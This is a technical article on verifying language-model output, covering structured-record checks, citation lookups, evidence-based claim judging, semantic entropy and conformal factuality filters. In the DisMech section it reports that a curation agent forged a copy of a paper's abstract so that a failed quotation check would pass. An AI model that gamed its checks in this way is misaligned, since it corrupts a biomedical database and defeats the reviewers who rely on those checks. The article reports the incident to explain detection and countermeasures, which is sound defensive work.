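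Enforcing the schema sometimes improved accuracy. On research papers, it raised the share of correct fields from 6% to 51% for GPT-5.2 and from 0% to 32% for GPT-5, which had often returned nothing when the schema was only in the prompt. On credit agreements, it lowered GPT-5's share from 87% to 70%. These models are now several releases old and the providers may have raised their limits, so a developer has to test both modes on the actual schema and model.

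### One record for aspirin

Structure is more useful after generation. In the paracetamol example of the previous section, a program had to work out what "4 g" referred to before it could check the figure. In a record the field name settles that, so each field is close to an atomic claim and can have a test of its own. Suppose a model produces this record:

```json
{
  "name": "aspirin",
  "cas_number": "58-08-2",
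  "formula": "C9H8O4",
  "molar_mass_g_mol": 180.16,
  "melting_point_c": 153
}
```

Two of the fields are wrong. The CAS registry number, which identifies a chemical substance, is caffeine's (58-08-2) rather than aspirin's (50-78-2). The melting point should be about 135 °C.

The number has the right format, which is two to seven digits, then two digits, then one. The last digit is a check digit. To test it, a program takes the other digits from right to left, multiplies them by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and adds up the results:

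8 × 1 + 0 × 2 + 8 × 3 + 5 × 4 = 52.

The sum ends in 2, as the number does, so the number passes. A check digit is meant to catch copying errors, but it misses even some of these. For example, changing the 0 to a 5 gives 58-58-2, the number for a form of the antibiotic puromycin, which also passes because its sum is 62. An invented number has about a one in ten chance of passing.

The table runs both errors through a series of checks, starting with the cheapest.

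| Check | Caffeine's number | 153 °C | An error that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type, range and unit | Passes | Passes | Any plausible value |
| The identifier exists | Passes | Does not apply | A real identifier for something else |
| The identifier matches its label | Caught | Does not apply | A matching pair for the wrong subject |
| The fields agree with each other | Caught, if a registry supplies the formula | Passes | A mistake repeated in every field |
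| A quotation appears in the cited source | Does not apply | Caught | A real quotation that does not support the claim |

#### Type, range and unit

A range of −200 °C to 400 °C for melting points would reject 9,000 °C but accept 153 °C. It would also accept 275, aspirin's melting point in degrees Fahrenheit. Putting the unit in the field name, as above, makes that error less likely but doesn't detect it. As with paracetamol, someone would have to look up the right value before setting a narrower range.

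#### Does the identifier exist?

This check requires a full list of identifiers and the closed-world assumption, which treats any identifier missing from the list as invalid. Tesseract Academy inserted invented but well-formed identifiers into biomedical data and ran two validators. One used the open-world assumption and accepted every altered dataset. The other checked each identifier against the list of declared terms. It caught every invented identifier and didn't reject any clean data.

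Caffeine's number passes because it is real. An existence check catches an invention but not a mix-up between two real things.

#### Does the identifier match its label?

A program can catch the mix-up by looking up 58-08-2, finding "caffeine" and comparing that with the name in the record. Biologists have the same problem with ontologies, which are controlled vocabularies where every concept has an identifier, an official label and a place in a hierarchy. The validator described in LinkML's *Anti-Hallucination Guardrails* has the model supply both the identifier and the label. (LinkML is a language for writing schemas, used mainly in biomedicine.) It then makes three tests:

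- The identifier exists. GO:9999999 looks like a term from the Gene Ontology, a vocabulary for what genes do, but no such term exists.
- The term belongs to the branch of the hierarchy that the field allows. "Protein binding" is a molecular function, so a field for biological processes should reject it even when its identifier and label are correct.
- The label is the official one. GO:0005515 means "protein binding", so the validator rejects a record that labels it "DNA binding".

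LinkML argues that a model will rarely get two linked facts right by chance. This argument is convincing for invented identifiers, but less convincing when the model has picked the wrong concept. If a patient has hypotonia (low muscle tone) and the model chooses "muscle weakness" with the correct identifier for muscle weakness, the output passes all three tests.

Exact matching can reject correct records that use synonyms. If a chemical registry lists aspirin as acetylsalicylic acid, for example, the validator will reject "aspirin" unless it also has a list of other names.

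LinkML also recommends returning the error message to the model so it can try again. The message contains the expected label, so a model can pass validation by copying that label and keeping the wrong identifier. It seems safer to withhold the label or have the model search for the term again.

#### Do the fields agree with each other?

The formula and the mass in the record agree, because nine carbon, eight hydrogen and four oxygen atoms have a combined molar mass of 180.16 g/mol. If the program also retrieves the registered formula for 58-08-2, it gets C8H10N4O2, which conflicts with both. The same kind of test works on clinical trials, where the group sizes should add up to the number of participants.

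Comparing the fields with each other won't catch a wrong melting point, because nothing else in the record determines it. It also won't catch a consistent mistake. If someone asked about aspirin and the model filled in every field for caffeine, including the name, the fields would all agree. Catching that error requires comparing the record with the question.

#### Does the quotation appear in the source?

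Checking the melting point requires an outside source. A schema can require the model to name a document and copy the sentence that contains the value, and a program can search the document for that exact sentence. If the model invents the sentence "Aspirin melts at 153 °C", the search fails. If it copies the real sentence, which gives 135 °C, the program can compare that value with the 153 in the field.

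The Disorder Mechanisms Knowledge Base, a database of more than 1,600 diseases, relies heavily on this check. AI agents write most of its content. According to its site, DisMech, human reviewers approve changes without re-deriving every assertion. *Agentic Biomedical Curation*, a draft paper from the project, describes three automatic checks that a change must pass, none of which uses a language model. The first tests the record against the schema, the second tests identifiers and labels, and the third searches a stored copy of the source for the exact words of each quotation. To handle synonyms, the database has one field for the official label, which must match exactly, and another for the name that clinicians prefer.

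The quotation check allows no approximate matches. It sometimes rejects a genuine quotation because of a stray space, but it catches invented and paraphrased quotations and many that the agent attached to the wrong paper. According to the paper, these errors survive all three checks:

- A genuine quotation comes from a real paper that has no bearing on the claim.
- A paper shows that a symptom is associated with a disease, and the agent cites it for how often the symptom occurs.
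- The agent records a study of animals as evidence about people.
- The agent deletes evidence against a claim. The checks test what a record contains, so they cannot notice that something has gone.

For these cases the project depends on written rules, a second language model whose comments are advisory, and people.

An agent can defeat even an exact test by forging the source. In one incident, an agent added a claim with a plausible quotation, and the check failed because the quotation was not in the stored copy of the paper. The agent had instructions to resolve the failure, so it wrote a false copy of the paper's abstract that contained the quotation, and all three checks then passed. The project has since forbidden agents to edit stored copies by hand and has added a test for known signs of forgery. *Agentic Biomedical Curation* acknowledges that a well-formed forgery could still get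 through, because the stored files have no checksum of their content and some agents can still write to the folder. The project plans to close this gap by downloading the source again and comparing the two versions.

The paper also describes an experiment that would switch off each check in turn and count the errors each time, but it reports no results. Its claim that the schema check catches the most errors is based on the developers' experience.

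### When the identifier is a citation

A reference can also be a structured record, with fields for the authors, title, year and identifier. Matching titles alone is error-prone. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) compared its matching program with human judgement on 100 model-generated citations. Of the citations the program called fabricated, 88% were fabricated. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), a model with web search rechecked 75 citations that a similar program had classed as hallucinated and found that 8 were real. Both programs checked model output. In ordinary papers, where fabrication is much rarer, a larger share of the flagged citations would be real.

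*The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), which tested answers about rare neuromuscular diseases, used PubMed identifiers because each one belongs to exactly one publication and a program can look it up in under ten seconds. But the identifiers have no check digit, and PubMed has assigned tens of millions of them roughly in sequence, so most eight-digit numbers up to the latest one belong to some paper. If a model invents such a number, it will usually belong to a real article on an unrelated subject. Checking only that an identifier exists therefore catches few invented ones, so the program has to compare the title it finds with the title or topic the model gave.

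The developers of an open database of rare-disease genes tested lookups of this kind. They ran a model 640 times, on 40 genes, with four randomness settings and four sets of instructions. They counted fabricated references (Type I errors) and real papers on the wrong topic that do not support the claim (Type II errors). With no guidance, 95.9% of the model's citations were Type II errors, as one would expect if it was inventing identifiers in a range where most numbers belong to real papers. When the system checked each identifier against PubMed as it worked, both error rates fell to zero.

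Removing nearly all the wrong-topic citations is a large improvement, and it is plausible because the lookup returns a title that makes an unrelated paper obvious. The zero deserves more caution because the definition of Type II combines two faults that need different tests. The first is citing a paper on the wrong topic, such as a heart disease paper cited for a gene that affects the eye, and a lookup can catch this from the title. The second is citing a paper about the right gene that fails to show what the model claims. Its title looks suitable, so a lookup can miss it. If the scoring relied on the same lookup as the filter, a result close to zero was almost guaranteed.

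The reported figures are also hard to reconcile. The full procedure, which added further steps to the lookup, had a Type II rate of 6.5%, higher than that of the lookup alone. Elsewhere the developers give the rate for the full procedure as zero, based on 508 verified citations from 160 runs. The two rates may have different denominators, for example all the citations the model proposed in one case and only those that passed verification in the other. A rate per surviving citation doesn't show how many claims lost their only reference during the procedure, which a reader of the database would want to know. In a separate audit of 179 identifiers, 99.4% were valid and none was a Type I error, so one identifier was apparently invalid without counting as fabricated. People also checked at least 50 entries and found fewer than 0.5% Type II errors. That is better evidence than an automatic score,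 but it comes from the same team.

*The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* tests separately for fabricated and misattributed references. It looked up 1,147 identifiers and judged each paper's relevance by searching its title for 30 disease terms. It then took 200 pairs of a claim and a cited paper from its own system and had GPT-4.1 compare each claim with the paper's abstract. Only 1% of the abstracts explicitly contradicted the claim, but this count misses misattributed references whose abstracts never mention the claim. *A two-stage RAG-LLM pipeline for roadmapping neuroscience research in operational environments* makes the same distinction. Its program flags any cited title that was not among the documents it had retrieved, while human reviewers look for cases where a real paper's findings are misrepresented.

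Automatic checks also make a clean reference list a weaker sign of quality, because a system that verifies and repairs its references can produce a clean list whether or not the rest of the paper is sound. *Citation Hallucination Determines Success* compared six AI systems that write medical research papers and treated the accuracy of their references as the best signal of the papers' quality. The rate of hallucinated references ranged from 2.9% to 36.8%. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, objected that the study had itself improved the best system's references by adding a step that verifies and repairs them.

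## How well does checking claims against evidence work?

A lookup can show that a cited paper exists and is about the right gene. To find out whether the paper supports the claim, a person or a program has to read it. Most programs that attempt this follow the same procedure, whose first four steps Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *JointCQ*, call the standard pipeline:

1. Split the answer into atomic claims.
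2. Write a search query for each claim.
3. Retrieve evidence, such as abstracts or web pages.
4. Judge whether the evidence entails the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open.
5. Keep, correct or delete the claim.

### One sentence through five steps

Suppose a research assistant writes: "In adults with kidney disease, solvaretin lowered systolic pressure by 9 mmHg more than placebo and did not cause dizziness." The only trial of this invented drug did find a difference of 9 mmHg and no extra dizziness, but it excluded people with kidney disease. A careless split produces two claims:

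- Solvaretin lowered systolic pressure by 9 mmHg more than placebo.
- Solvaretin did not cause dizziness.

The trial supports both claims, so the checker keeps the false sentence, even though nobody has tested the drug in the patients it describes. Splitting can also turn a true sentence into a false claim, for example by leaving out the low-salt diet that a drug needs in order to work.

Each later step can add an error of its own:

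| Step | Typical error | What happens to the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Split | A condition disappears, or the program skips a claim | "In adults with kidney disease" is gone |
| Query | The query is too vague | "Solvaretin trial" finds a press release, while "solvaretin kidney disease" would have found the exclusion |
| Retrieve | The decisive passage is missing | The abstract doesn't mention whom the trial excluded |
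| Judge | Related evidence passes for support | The judge takes "412 adults" to include adults with kidney disease |
| Correct or delete | The edit changes the meaning of what remains | The program deletes the opening phrase, and the sentence now seems to apply to everyone |

These errors accumulate. If each of the five steps independently went right 95% of the time, all five would go right for only about 77% of claims.

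Xu and colleagues tried to reduce the errors in the first two steps by training one model to do both. They kept only training examples in which the original question and answer supported every claim, the claims together covered all the checkable facts, and each claim made sense on its own. A strict version of the first test should catch the lost kidney condition. The queries mattered as well. When the team searched for the claims themselves instead of writing separate queries, the overall F1 score for detecting hallucinations fell by 4.8 points out of 100. F1 combines precision *P* (the share of flags that are correct) and recall *R* (the share of hallucinations that the checker flags):

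F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

With both improvements, the system correctly judged about 80% of the English sentences and 76% of the Chinese sentences that it could verify. The questions were on general knowledge, and the evidence was the top ten snippets from a Google search. The main scoring counted claims that the system could not verify as free of hallucination. This is lenient for science, where a search often finds nothing about an invented detail.

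### Judging claims about scientific papers

The SciHal 2025 contest tested the fourth step alone, because the organisers supplied both the claims and the abstracts. In the final ranking, the best system scored a weighted F1 of 0.62 with three labels and 0.47 with all eight, according to Li and colleagues. (Weighted F1 averages the F1 of each label, with common labels counting for more.)

These low scores come from an unusually hard test, which contained only claims on which a specialist and a language model had disagreed. *Detecting Hallucinations in Scientific Claims by Combining Prompting Strategies* (Cao, Yu and Subbalakshmi, 2025) describes the system that came second in the three-label contest. On training claims, that system got 87% of labels right where the specialist and the model had agreed and 62% where they had disagreed. The 87% figure overstates the system's accuracy, since claims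 that one language model had already labelled correctly are likely to be easy for another.

People do not do much better on the disputed claims. The first specialist would score about 0.54 with three labels and 0.43 with eight if graded the same way against the second specialist's labels. The comparison is loose because the contestants were scored against the final labels, which a third specialist settled. Still, a system can't score much higher than this without learning the habits of particular annotators.

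The winners seem to have done some of that. The table shows scores Schopf and colleagues report for the three-label task, on the half of the test data that was open during the contest.

| Approach | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-R1, splitting each claim first | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-R1, instructions only | 0.49 |
| DeBERTa-v3, trained on SciHal labels | 0.57 |
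| Majority vote of three small trained models | 0.60 |

DeBERTa-v3 is much smaller than the two general-purpose models, but it had already trained on about 885,000 sentence pairs labelled for entailment. Training on SciHal then taught it how these annotators applied the labels, including their inconsistencies, which written instructions could not convey. The general-purpose models are also old, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

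The kind of error a model makes matters more than its overall score. In one analysis by Cao and colleagues, a prompted model recognised 86% of the claims that the abstracts supported, but only 24% of those that the abstracts left open. Only 55% of the claims it labelled as supported actually were, so an operator who published everything it approved would publish many claims with no evidence behind them. Asking a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to write a justification before choosing a label raised its share of correct labels on the easier claims from 65% to 75%.

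#### Questions about whole papers

*Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)* (Sinha, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) is a second dataset, with whole papers as evidence. It has 900 questions in nine languages about award-winning computational linguistics papers. Sixteen openly available models produced more than 7,000 answers. The prompt gave the models the title, an author and sometimes the abstract, so they had to supply most details from memory. The question writers then marked each answer for factual errors.

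Six ready-made detectors all did badly. The best had a macro-F1 (the plain average of the F1 for answers with errors and the F1 for answers without) of 0.459. Part of the problem was that a paper was too long for the detectors, so the program cut it into passages, scored the answer against each one and kept the highest probability of a hallucination. Most passages have nothing to do with a given fact, so even a true answer can look unsupported when scored against one of them. But giving detectors only the relevant section did not reliably help. On English answers, it raised one detector's F1 by 0.12 and lowered another's by 0.03.

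A checker also cannot save effort by looking only at obscure papers. Sinha and colleagues found no significant difference in citation counts between the papers behind hallucinated answers and the rest. However, the papers they studied were prize winners, which may all be too well known for a difference to show.

A contest on the same data had much better results. The table gives the English scores from Sinha, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *SHROOM-CAP*.

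| System | Retrieves evidence | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | 0.919 |
| System built on trained Qwen models | Yes | 0.863 |
| GPT-oss-20B, instructions only | No | 0.648 |
| Self-check by Gemma 2 9B | No | 0.527 |
| Small trained Qwen classifier | Yes | 0.512 |
| Random labels | No | 0.415 |

The two best systems retrieved evidence, but so did the small classifier, which scored lower than a self-check that used no evidence. So evidence helps only if the judge can use it. The scores also come from only 240 answers to 30 questions, and two small, old models wrote the answers. Their mistakes may be easier to spot than those of current models.

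In Bengali, Gujarati, Malayalam and Telugu, the best scores were between 0.64 and 0.72. One of the two systems entered for Malayalam did worse than random labels.

### Claims that someone has to compute

Some true claims don't appear in any document. A checker has to count thousands of rows, for example, to test the claim that "most of the chlorine compounds in this toxicology database cause cancer."

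*CLAIMDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) contains 53,368 claims of this sort, built from 80 real databases, including ones on healthcare, biology and chemistry. The average database has 11 tables and 4.6 million records, which would be about 110 million tokens as text, far more than a model can read at once. The models therefore had to write queries in SQL, the standard database language, and base their verdicts on the results. Each could make up to 20 queries per claim.

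GPT-5-mini was the most accurate of the 30 models tested, with 83% of its verdicts correct, while 17 models scored below 55%. Guessing at random among the three verdicts would score 33%. GPT-5-mini scored only 37% without access to the database, so it was not relying on memory. The test left out the largest models of the time, and current models would probably do better.

The models differed most on claims that the database could not settle, such as one about homeschooling when the tables list only school enrolment.

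| Model | True claims recognised | False claims recognised | Unsettled claims recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 75% | 95% | 78% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 68% |
| Qwen3 8B | 31% | 31% | 94% |

The first two models often gave a definite verdict where none was possible. Qwen3 8B called most claims unsettled, even when the answer was in the tables. A ban on hallucinations needs a checker that avoids both faults, or it will approve invented claims or block sound ones.

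The database accepted 93% of GPT-5-mini's queries and 99% of Claude Haiku 4.5's, so Theologitis and colleagues attribute most of the stronger models' errors to queries that ran properly but retrieved the wrong data. This can easily happen with the toxicology database, which marks a carcinogenic molecule with "+" and a harmless one with "−". The benchmark explains the symbols, but a checker that misread them would count correctly and return the opposite verdict.

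### Checking without any evidence

Retrieval takes time, and sometimes there is nothing to retrieve. Other methods look only at the model that wrote the answer. The simplest is repeated sampling: ask the same question several times and distrust the answer if the replies disagree. Comparing the words won't do, since "9 mmHg" and "nine points" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by comparing meanings:

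1. Sample several answers to the question (they used ten).
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other.
3. Measure how widely the answers spread over the groups.

In its simplest form, with *pᵢ* as the share of answers in group *i*, the semantic entropy is

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*.

Suppose an operator asks a model ten times how much solvaretin lowered systolic blood pressure. The correct answer is 9 mmHg, and the operator flags any set of answers with an entropy above 0.5.

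| Ten answers | Semantic entropy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nine give 9, one gives 12 | 0.33 | Passes |
| Five give 9, three give 12, two give 19 | 1.03 | Flagged |
| All ten give 19 | 0 | Passes |

The second row shows a typical confabulation. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a Llama 2 model for the function of a protein called STARD10, it named a different function almost every time, so the entropy was high. The third row shows an error that entropy misses, because entropy measures disagreement between answers, and a model that has learned a wrong number well gives the same number every time. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit and claim only that their method detects confabulations.

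Grouping can also fail. In one of their examples, the method put answers with a full date and answers with only the year in different groups, and raised a false alarm.

#### How good a detector is

Researchers usually compare such detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half. If two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.3, and two right ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the wrong answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

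AUROC does not depend on how common errors are, so a detector with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms when errors are rare, as with fabricated references. The operator also cannot choose a threshold from AUROC alone, a problem that conformal prediction addresses.

Across 30 combinations of model and task, including questions from the life sciences, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79. Three alternatives, including entropy computed from the exact wording, scored about 0.69 or 0.70. For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and compared the claim with three new answers to each question. This version also did better than asking the model whether each claim was true, but it still has the problems that come with splitting text into claims.

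#### Errors that a model repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well semantic entropy detects errors that a model repeats. They sampled 15 extra answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if every answer meant the same wrong thing. Across four models and two sets of questions, one of them about science, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied, but 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent errors, which is no better than guessing. This is almost true by definition, because a self-consistent error has an entropy of about zero and no correct answer can score much lower.

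Larger models may not make fewer self-consistent errors. In the Qwen and Llama families, these errors stayed about as common or increased slightly as models grew, while errors that varied between samples became much rarer. If newer models follow the same pattern, repeated sampling will catch a shrinking share of the remaining errors. Some of the wrong answers that passed Kalai and colleagues' consistency check were presumably self-consistent errors.

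Another approach is to use a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states, which are the numbers the model computes internally while it processes an answer. Researchers train the probe on answers already marked right or wrong, in the hope that the two kinds leave different traces. Probes did better than entropy on self-consistent errors, but worse than they did on other errors. For Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, the AUROC fell from 0.92 on other errors to 0.79 on self-consistent ones. For a probe trained on trivia instead, it fell from 0.91 to 0.73. A probe also needs access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial chatbot usually lack.

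A second model can help detect errors that the first model repeats. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error. They also fed each answer to another model and trained a second probe on that model's hidden states. Combining the two probes raised the AUROC for detecting Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors on science questions from 0.79 to 0.87.

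### A direct comparison on scientists' biographies

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, ran both kinds of method on the same answers. Their test, Scientist QA, has 2,925 questions. Each names two similar scientists, gives a description that fits both, and adds one fact that rules one out. In their example, the model must choose whether Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein is the physicist who taught at a university and did not formulate special relativity. A model that associates relativity with Einstein may overlook the "not" and choose Einstein.

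The error is often a failure to use knowledge the model already has. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a low reasoning setting got 24% of the questions wrong, yet in 61% of those cases it correctly answered two separate questions about the deciding fact. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, its error rate fell to 0.2%.

For the comparison of detectors, Hu and colleagues used answers from Llama 3.1 8B.

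| Method | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Repeated answers | 0.528 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Repeated answers | 0.580 |
| Three classifiers | Hidden states | 0.569 to 0.657 |
| MiniCheck, one-sided | Full profiles | 0.809 |
| MiniCheck, contrastive | Full profiles | 0.987 |

Semantic entropy did little better than chance because the model was often confident when it was wrong. MiniCheck is a small model that judges whether a text supports a claim. The one-sided check measures support for the chosen scientist alone, while the contrastive check compares the two candidates. The comparison helps because the description fits both people, so the wrong scientist's profile can seem to support the choice until it is compared with the profile that fits better.

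Hu and colleagues caution that the methods did not have the same information. MiniCheck received the complete, correct profiles of both scientists after the model had answered, while the other methods received no evidence. The questions came from those same profiles, so MiniCheck's evidence always contained the deciding fact. A checker that has to search the literature may not find that fact, and most scientific claims do not come with a single rival to compare. The 0.987 is best read as what evidence checking can do after a perfect search. Even then, on questions where the model was known to have both relevant facts, the contrastive score was lower, at 0.926.

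### Search tools that verify their own references

Academic search tools such as Consensus, Undermind and Elicit apply evidence checking to one narrow question, whether a cited paper came from the search. A chatbot without retrieval can compose a reference from patterns in its training text. A search tool can prevent this with ordinary code, in a design that Tay describes:

1. The tool retrieves papers from an index and gives each a tag, such as R1 or R2.
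2. The model drafts an answer and cites the tags.
3. A script compares every tag with the list of retrieved papers. If one is not on the list, the model has to write the answer again.
4. Code, not the model, replaces the tags with full references and links.

If the index is sound, this rules out both invented papers and real papers that the search did not return. Tay tested 100 references, half from Consensus and half from Undermind. A checking service matched 93 of them, 14 of which had small errors such as a wrong year, and flagged the other 7 as suspicious. All 7 were real papers, but their references had defects such as missing identifiers or altered titles. An earlier study by Aljamaan and colleagues, which Tay cites, also found essentially no fabricated references from Elicit and SciSpace, but did find them from ChatGPT, Bing and Perplexity.

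None of the 100 references was fabricated, but the true rate of fabrication could still be as high as about 3%, if the sample was representative. All seven of the service's flags were false alarms, so a publisher that rejected papers based on them would have been wrong every time.

The script still can't detect misattributed references. The model can attach R1 to a statement it took from R2, or cite the right paper but overstate its findings, and in both cases the tag is on the list. Tay's test did not measure how often this happens. Some newer tools try to compare each sentence with the full text of the cited paper, but this requires the same entailment judgement that the SciHal systems and specialists struggled with.

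### When the evidence or the judge is wrong

A checker often can't get the evidence that would settle a claim. The full text may be behind a paywall, so the checker reads the abstract, which rarely covers dose adjustments, exclusions or uncommon side effects. SciHal's labels are based only on abstracts, so a correct claim that is supported only in the body of a paper counts as unverifiable. The operator then faces the same choice as with an incomplete table of drug interactions.

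A checker also examines only the claims an answer contains, so an answer can pass every check and still omit the finding the reader needed. When Li and colleagues analysed 136 pieces of user feedback on AI research assistants, the most common problem was that the answer missed the main concept (35%), compared with 21% for factual errors.

The evidence a checker finds may itself be false. Entailment tests whether a claim is faithful to its source, so a retracted trial supports a claim as well as a sound one does. Software can look up retraction notices, but these come late, if at all. Tay mentions a book on machine learning that Springer Nature retracted after failing to verify 25 of its 46 references. Before the retraction, a citation to the book would have passed a check. Indexes can also pick up fabricated records from the papers that cite them, and a search tool that uses such an index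 will retrieve the fabricated record, tag it and verify it.

The judge is usually a language model too. If it comes from the same family as the writer, it may have the same gaps in its knowledge, which is why Xu and colleagues prefer outside evidence to self-checks. It may also favour text from models like itself. Theologitis and colleagues used GPT-5 to write the claims for their benchmark, so to guard against this bias they had models from Microsoft, xAI and Mistral vet the claims. They discarded any claim that at least one judge rejected, about 14% of the total. On 150 claims that people had also checked, the panel caught all four faulty ones, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

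Using a judge from another developer lowers the risk of shared mistakes but doesn't remove it. The 9.6% figure for shared errors comes from one pair of models that were answering from memory, not judging evidence. Tan and colleagues suspect that repeated errors partly reflect misconceptions common in training data. If so, two developers who train on the same web pages would give their models many of the same misconceptions.

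## Can the share of false claims be bounded statistically?

An evidence check or a detector can score each claim, but an operator still has to decide what score is high enough. Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to set such a threshold with a guaranteed error rate on similar new cases. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applied it to the claims in a model's answer and called the result conformal factuality. The method deletes low-scoring claims rather than correcting them, and sets the cut-off so that a chosen share of the filtered answers contain no false claim.

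### How the threshold is set

The operator first chooses α, the error rate to tolerate, and then works through five steps:

1. Collect *n* questions of the kind the system will receive, have the model answer them, split each answer into atomic claims and label every claim true or false.
2. Score every claim, with higher scores for claims that seem more likely to be true.
3. For each labelled answer, find the lowest threshold above which every claim is true. This is the score of its highest-scoring false claim.
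4. Sort the *n* thresholds from lowest to highest and take the one at rank ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
5. In each new answer, delete every claim that does not score above that threshold.

With 99 labelled answers and α = 0.1, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the operator uses the 90th smallest threshold. Suppose it is 0.78, and a doctor asks about the trial of solvaretin, the invented blood-pressure drug. The model's answer contains five claims:

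| Claim | Score | In fact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial compared solvaretin with placebo | 0.97 | True | Kept |
| It lasted 12 weeks | 0.92 | True | Kept |
| It included 412 adults | 0.81 | True | Kept |
| Pressure fell by 9 mmHg more than on placebo | 0.66 | True | Deleted |
| Lindqvist and Mora confirmed the effect | 0.40 | False | Deleted |

The filter keeps the claims scored 0.97, 0.92 and 0.81. It removes the invented paper, but also the trial's main result, which is probably what the doctor wanted to know.

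The 90% comes from an argument about ranks. If someone labelled this new answer too, its own threshold would be 0.40, the score of its only false claim. The filtered answer has no false claims whenever its own threshold is no higher than 0.78, the 90th smallest of the 99 old thresholds. If the new question came from the same source as the labelled ones, the new answer's threshold is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks when sorted with the old ones. In 90 of those ranks it is no higher than 0.78, so the probability that the filtered answer has no false claims is at least 90%.

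In general, Mohri and Hashimoto prove that

1 − α ≤ *P*(no false claim in the filtered answer) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1),

where the upper limit requires that no two thresholds are equal. The proof assumes nothing about the model or the way it works. It doesn't even assume that the scores are any good. Random scores would satisfy the lower limit too, but false claims would then often score high, the threshold would rise, and the filter would delete most of the true claims along with the false ones.

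The best practical score in the paper came from repeated sampling. GPT-4 answered each question five more times, and a claim scored higher the more of those answers it appeared in. An error the model repeats every time therefore gets the top score, a weakness Tan and colleagues also found in semantic entropy. If more than about one labelled answer in ten contains such an error, a 90% target pushes the threshold to the top of the scale, and the guarantee holds only because the filter deletes nearly every claim.

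### What the 90% covers

The guarantee is that, on average over questions similar to the labelled ones, at least 90% of filtered answers contain no false claim. The 90% figure may not hold for a particular answer or kind of question. If three quarters of a hospital's questions are about common drugs and the rest are about rare diseases, the average is still 90% when 98% of the answers about common drugs are free of false claims but only 66% of those about rare diseases are.

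The figure is also an average over possible sets of labelled examples, and an operator usually has only one set. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled 50 answers for each of three tasks, then split each set in half 1,000 times, using one half to set the threshold and the other to test it. The average result followed the target closely, but results from single splits had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Some of that variation comes from testing on only 25 answers. With 99 labelled answers, the choice of examples alone would still give a standard deviation of about 3 points, so an operator who aims for 90% might easily get 87%.

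The guarantee applies to whole answers rather than individual claims, so up to 10% of answers may contain any number of errors. The share of false claims is zero in at least 90% of answers and cannot exceed 100% in the rest, so its average over all answers is at most 10%. The share can therefore be bounded if the method's assumptions hold and the operator accepts the losses.

### The cost in true claims and empty answers

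Mohri and Hashimoto's own results were fairly encouraging. When GPT-4 wrote short biographies, only about a quarter were free of false claims. Filtering raised this share to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share of answers without false claims by about 15 points. On competition mathematics, removing a tenth raised it by a similar amount.

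Later tests on smaller models found much heavier losses. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) filtered long answers about people, cities, books and similar subjects. With a target of only 80%, the standard method deleted 82% of the correct claims from Mistral 7B's answers and left fewer than four claims per answer.

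Filtering sometimes removes every claim from an answer. The method counts the empty answer as a success because it contains no false claim, so an operator who reports only the success rate can hide how rarely the system answers. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, therefore propose also reporting the share of answers that are not empty and the share of non-empty answers that are free of false claims. They also measure whether the filtered answer still contains enough information to answer the question, since filtering can remove the useful claims and leave only a few safe, trivial ones.

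These extra figures affect how to read the results in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026). The system searches up to three times for each question and uses what it finds to write the next query. Across two models and three sets of questions, 56% to 76% of unfiltered answers were fully supported. Filtering with a 95% target raised this to 96% to 97%, as the theory predicts, but only 4% to 31% of the claims survived, and 49% to 90% of the answers were empty. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini on two of the sets.

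| Questions | Target | Answers not empty | Claims kept | Non-empty answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 80% | 65% | 45% | 70% |
| | 90% | 32% | 20% | 74% |
| | 95% | 10% | 4% | 72% |
| TriviaQA | 80% | 93% | 81% | 81% |
| | 90% | 78% | 60% | 90% |
| | 95% | 48% | 31% | 95% |

A stricter target made the surviving answers more reliable on TriviaQA, but on Natural Questions it only reduced their number. At the 95% target there, a user would have seen one answer in ten, and 28% of those would have contained an unsupported claim.

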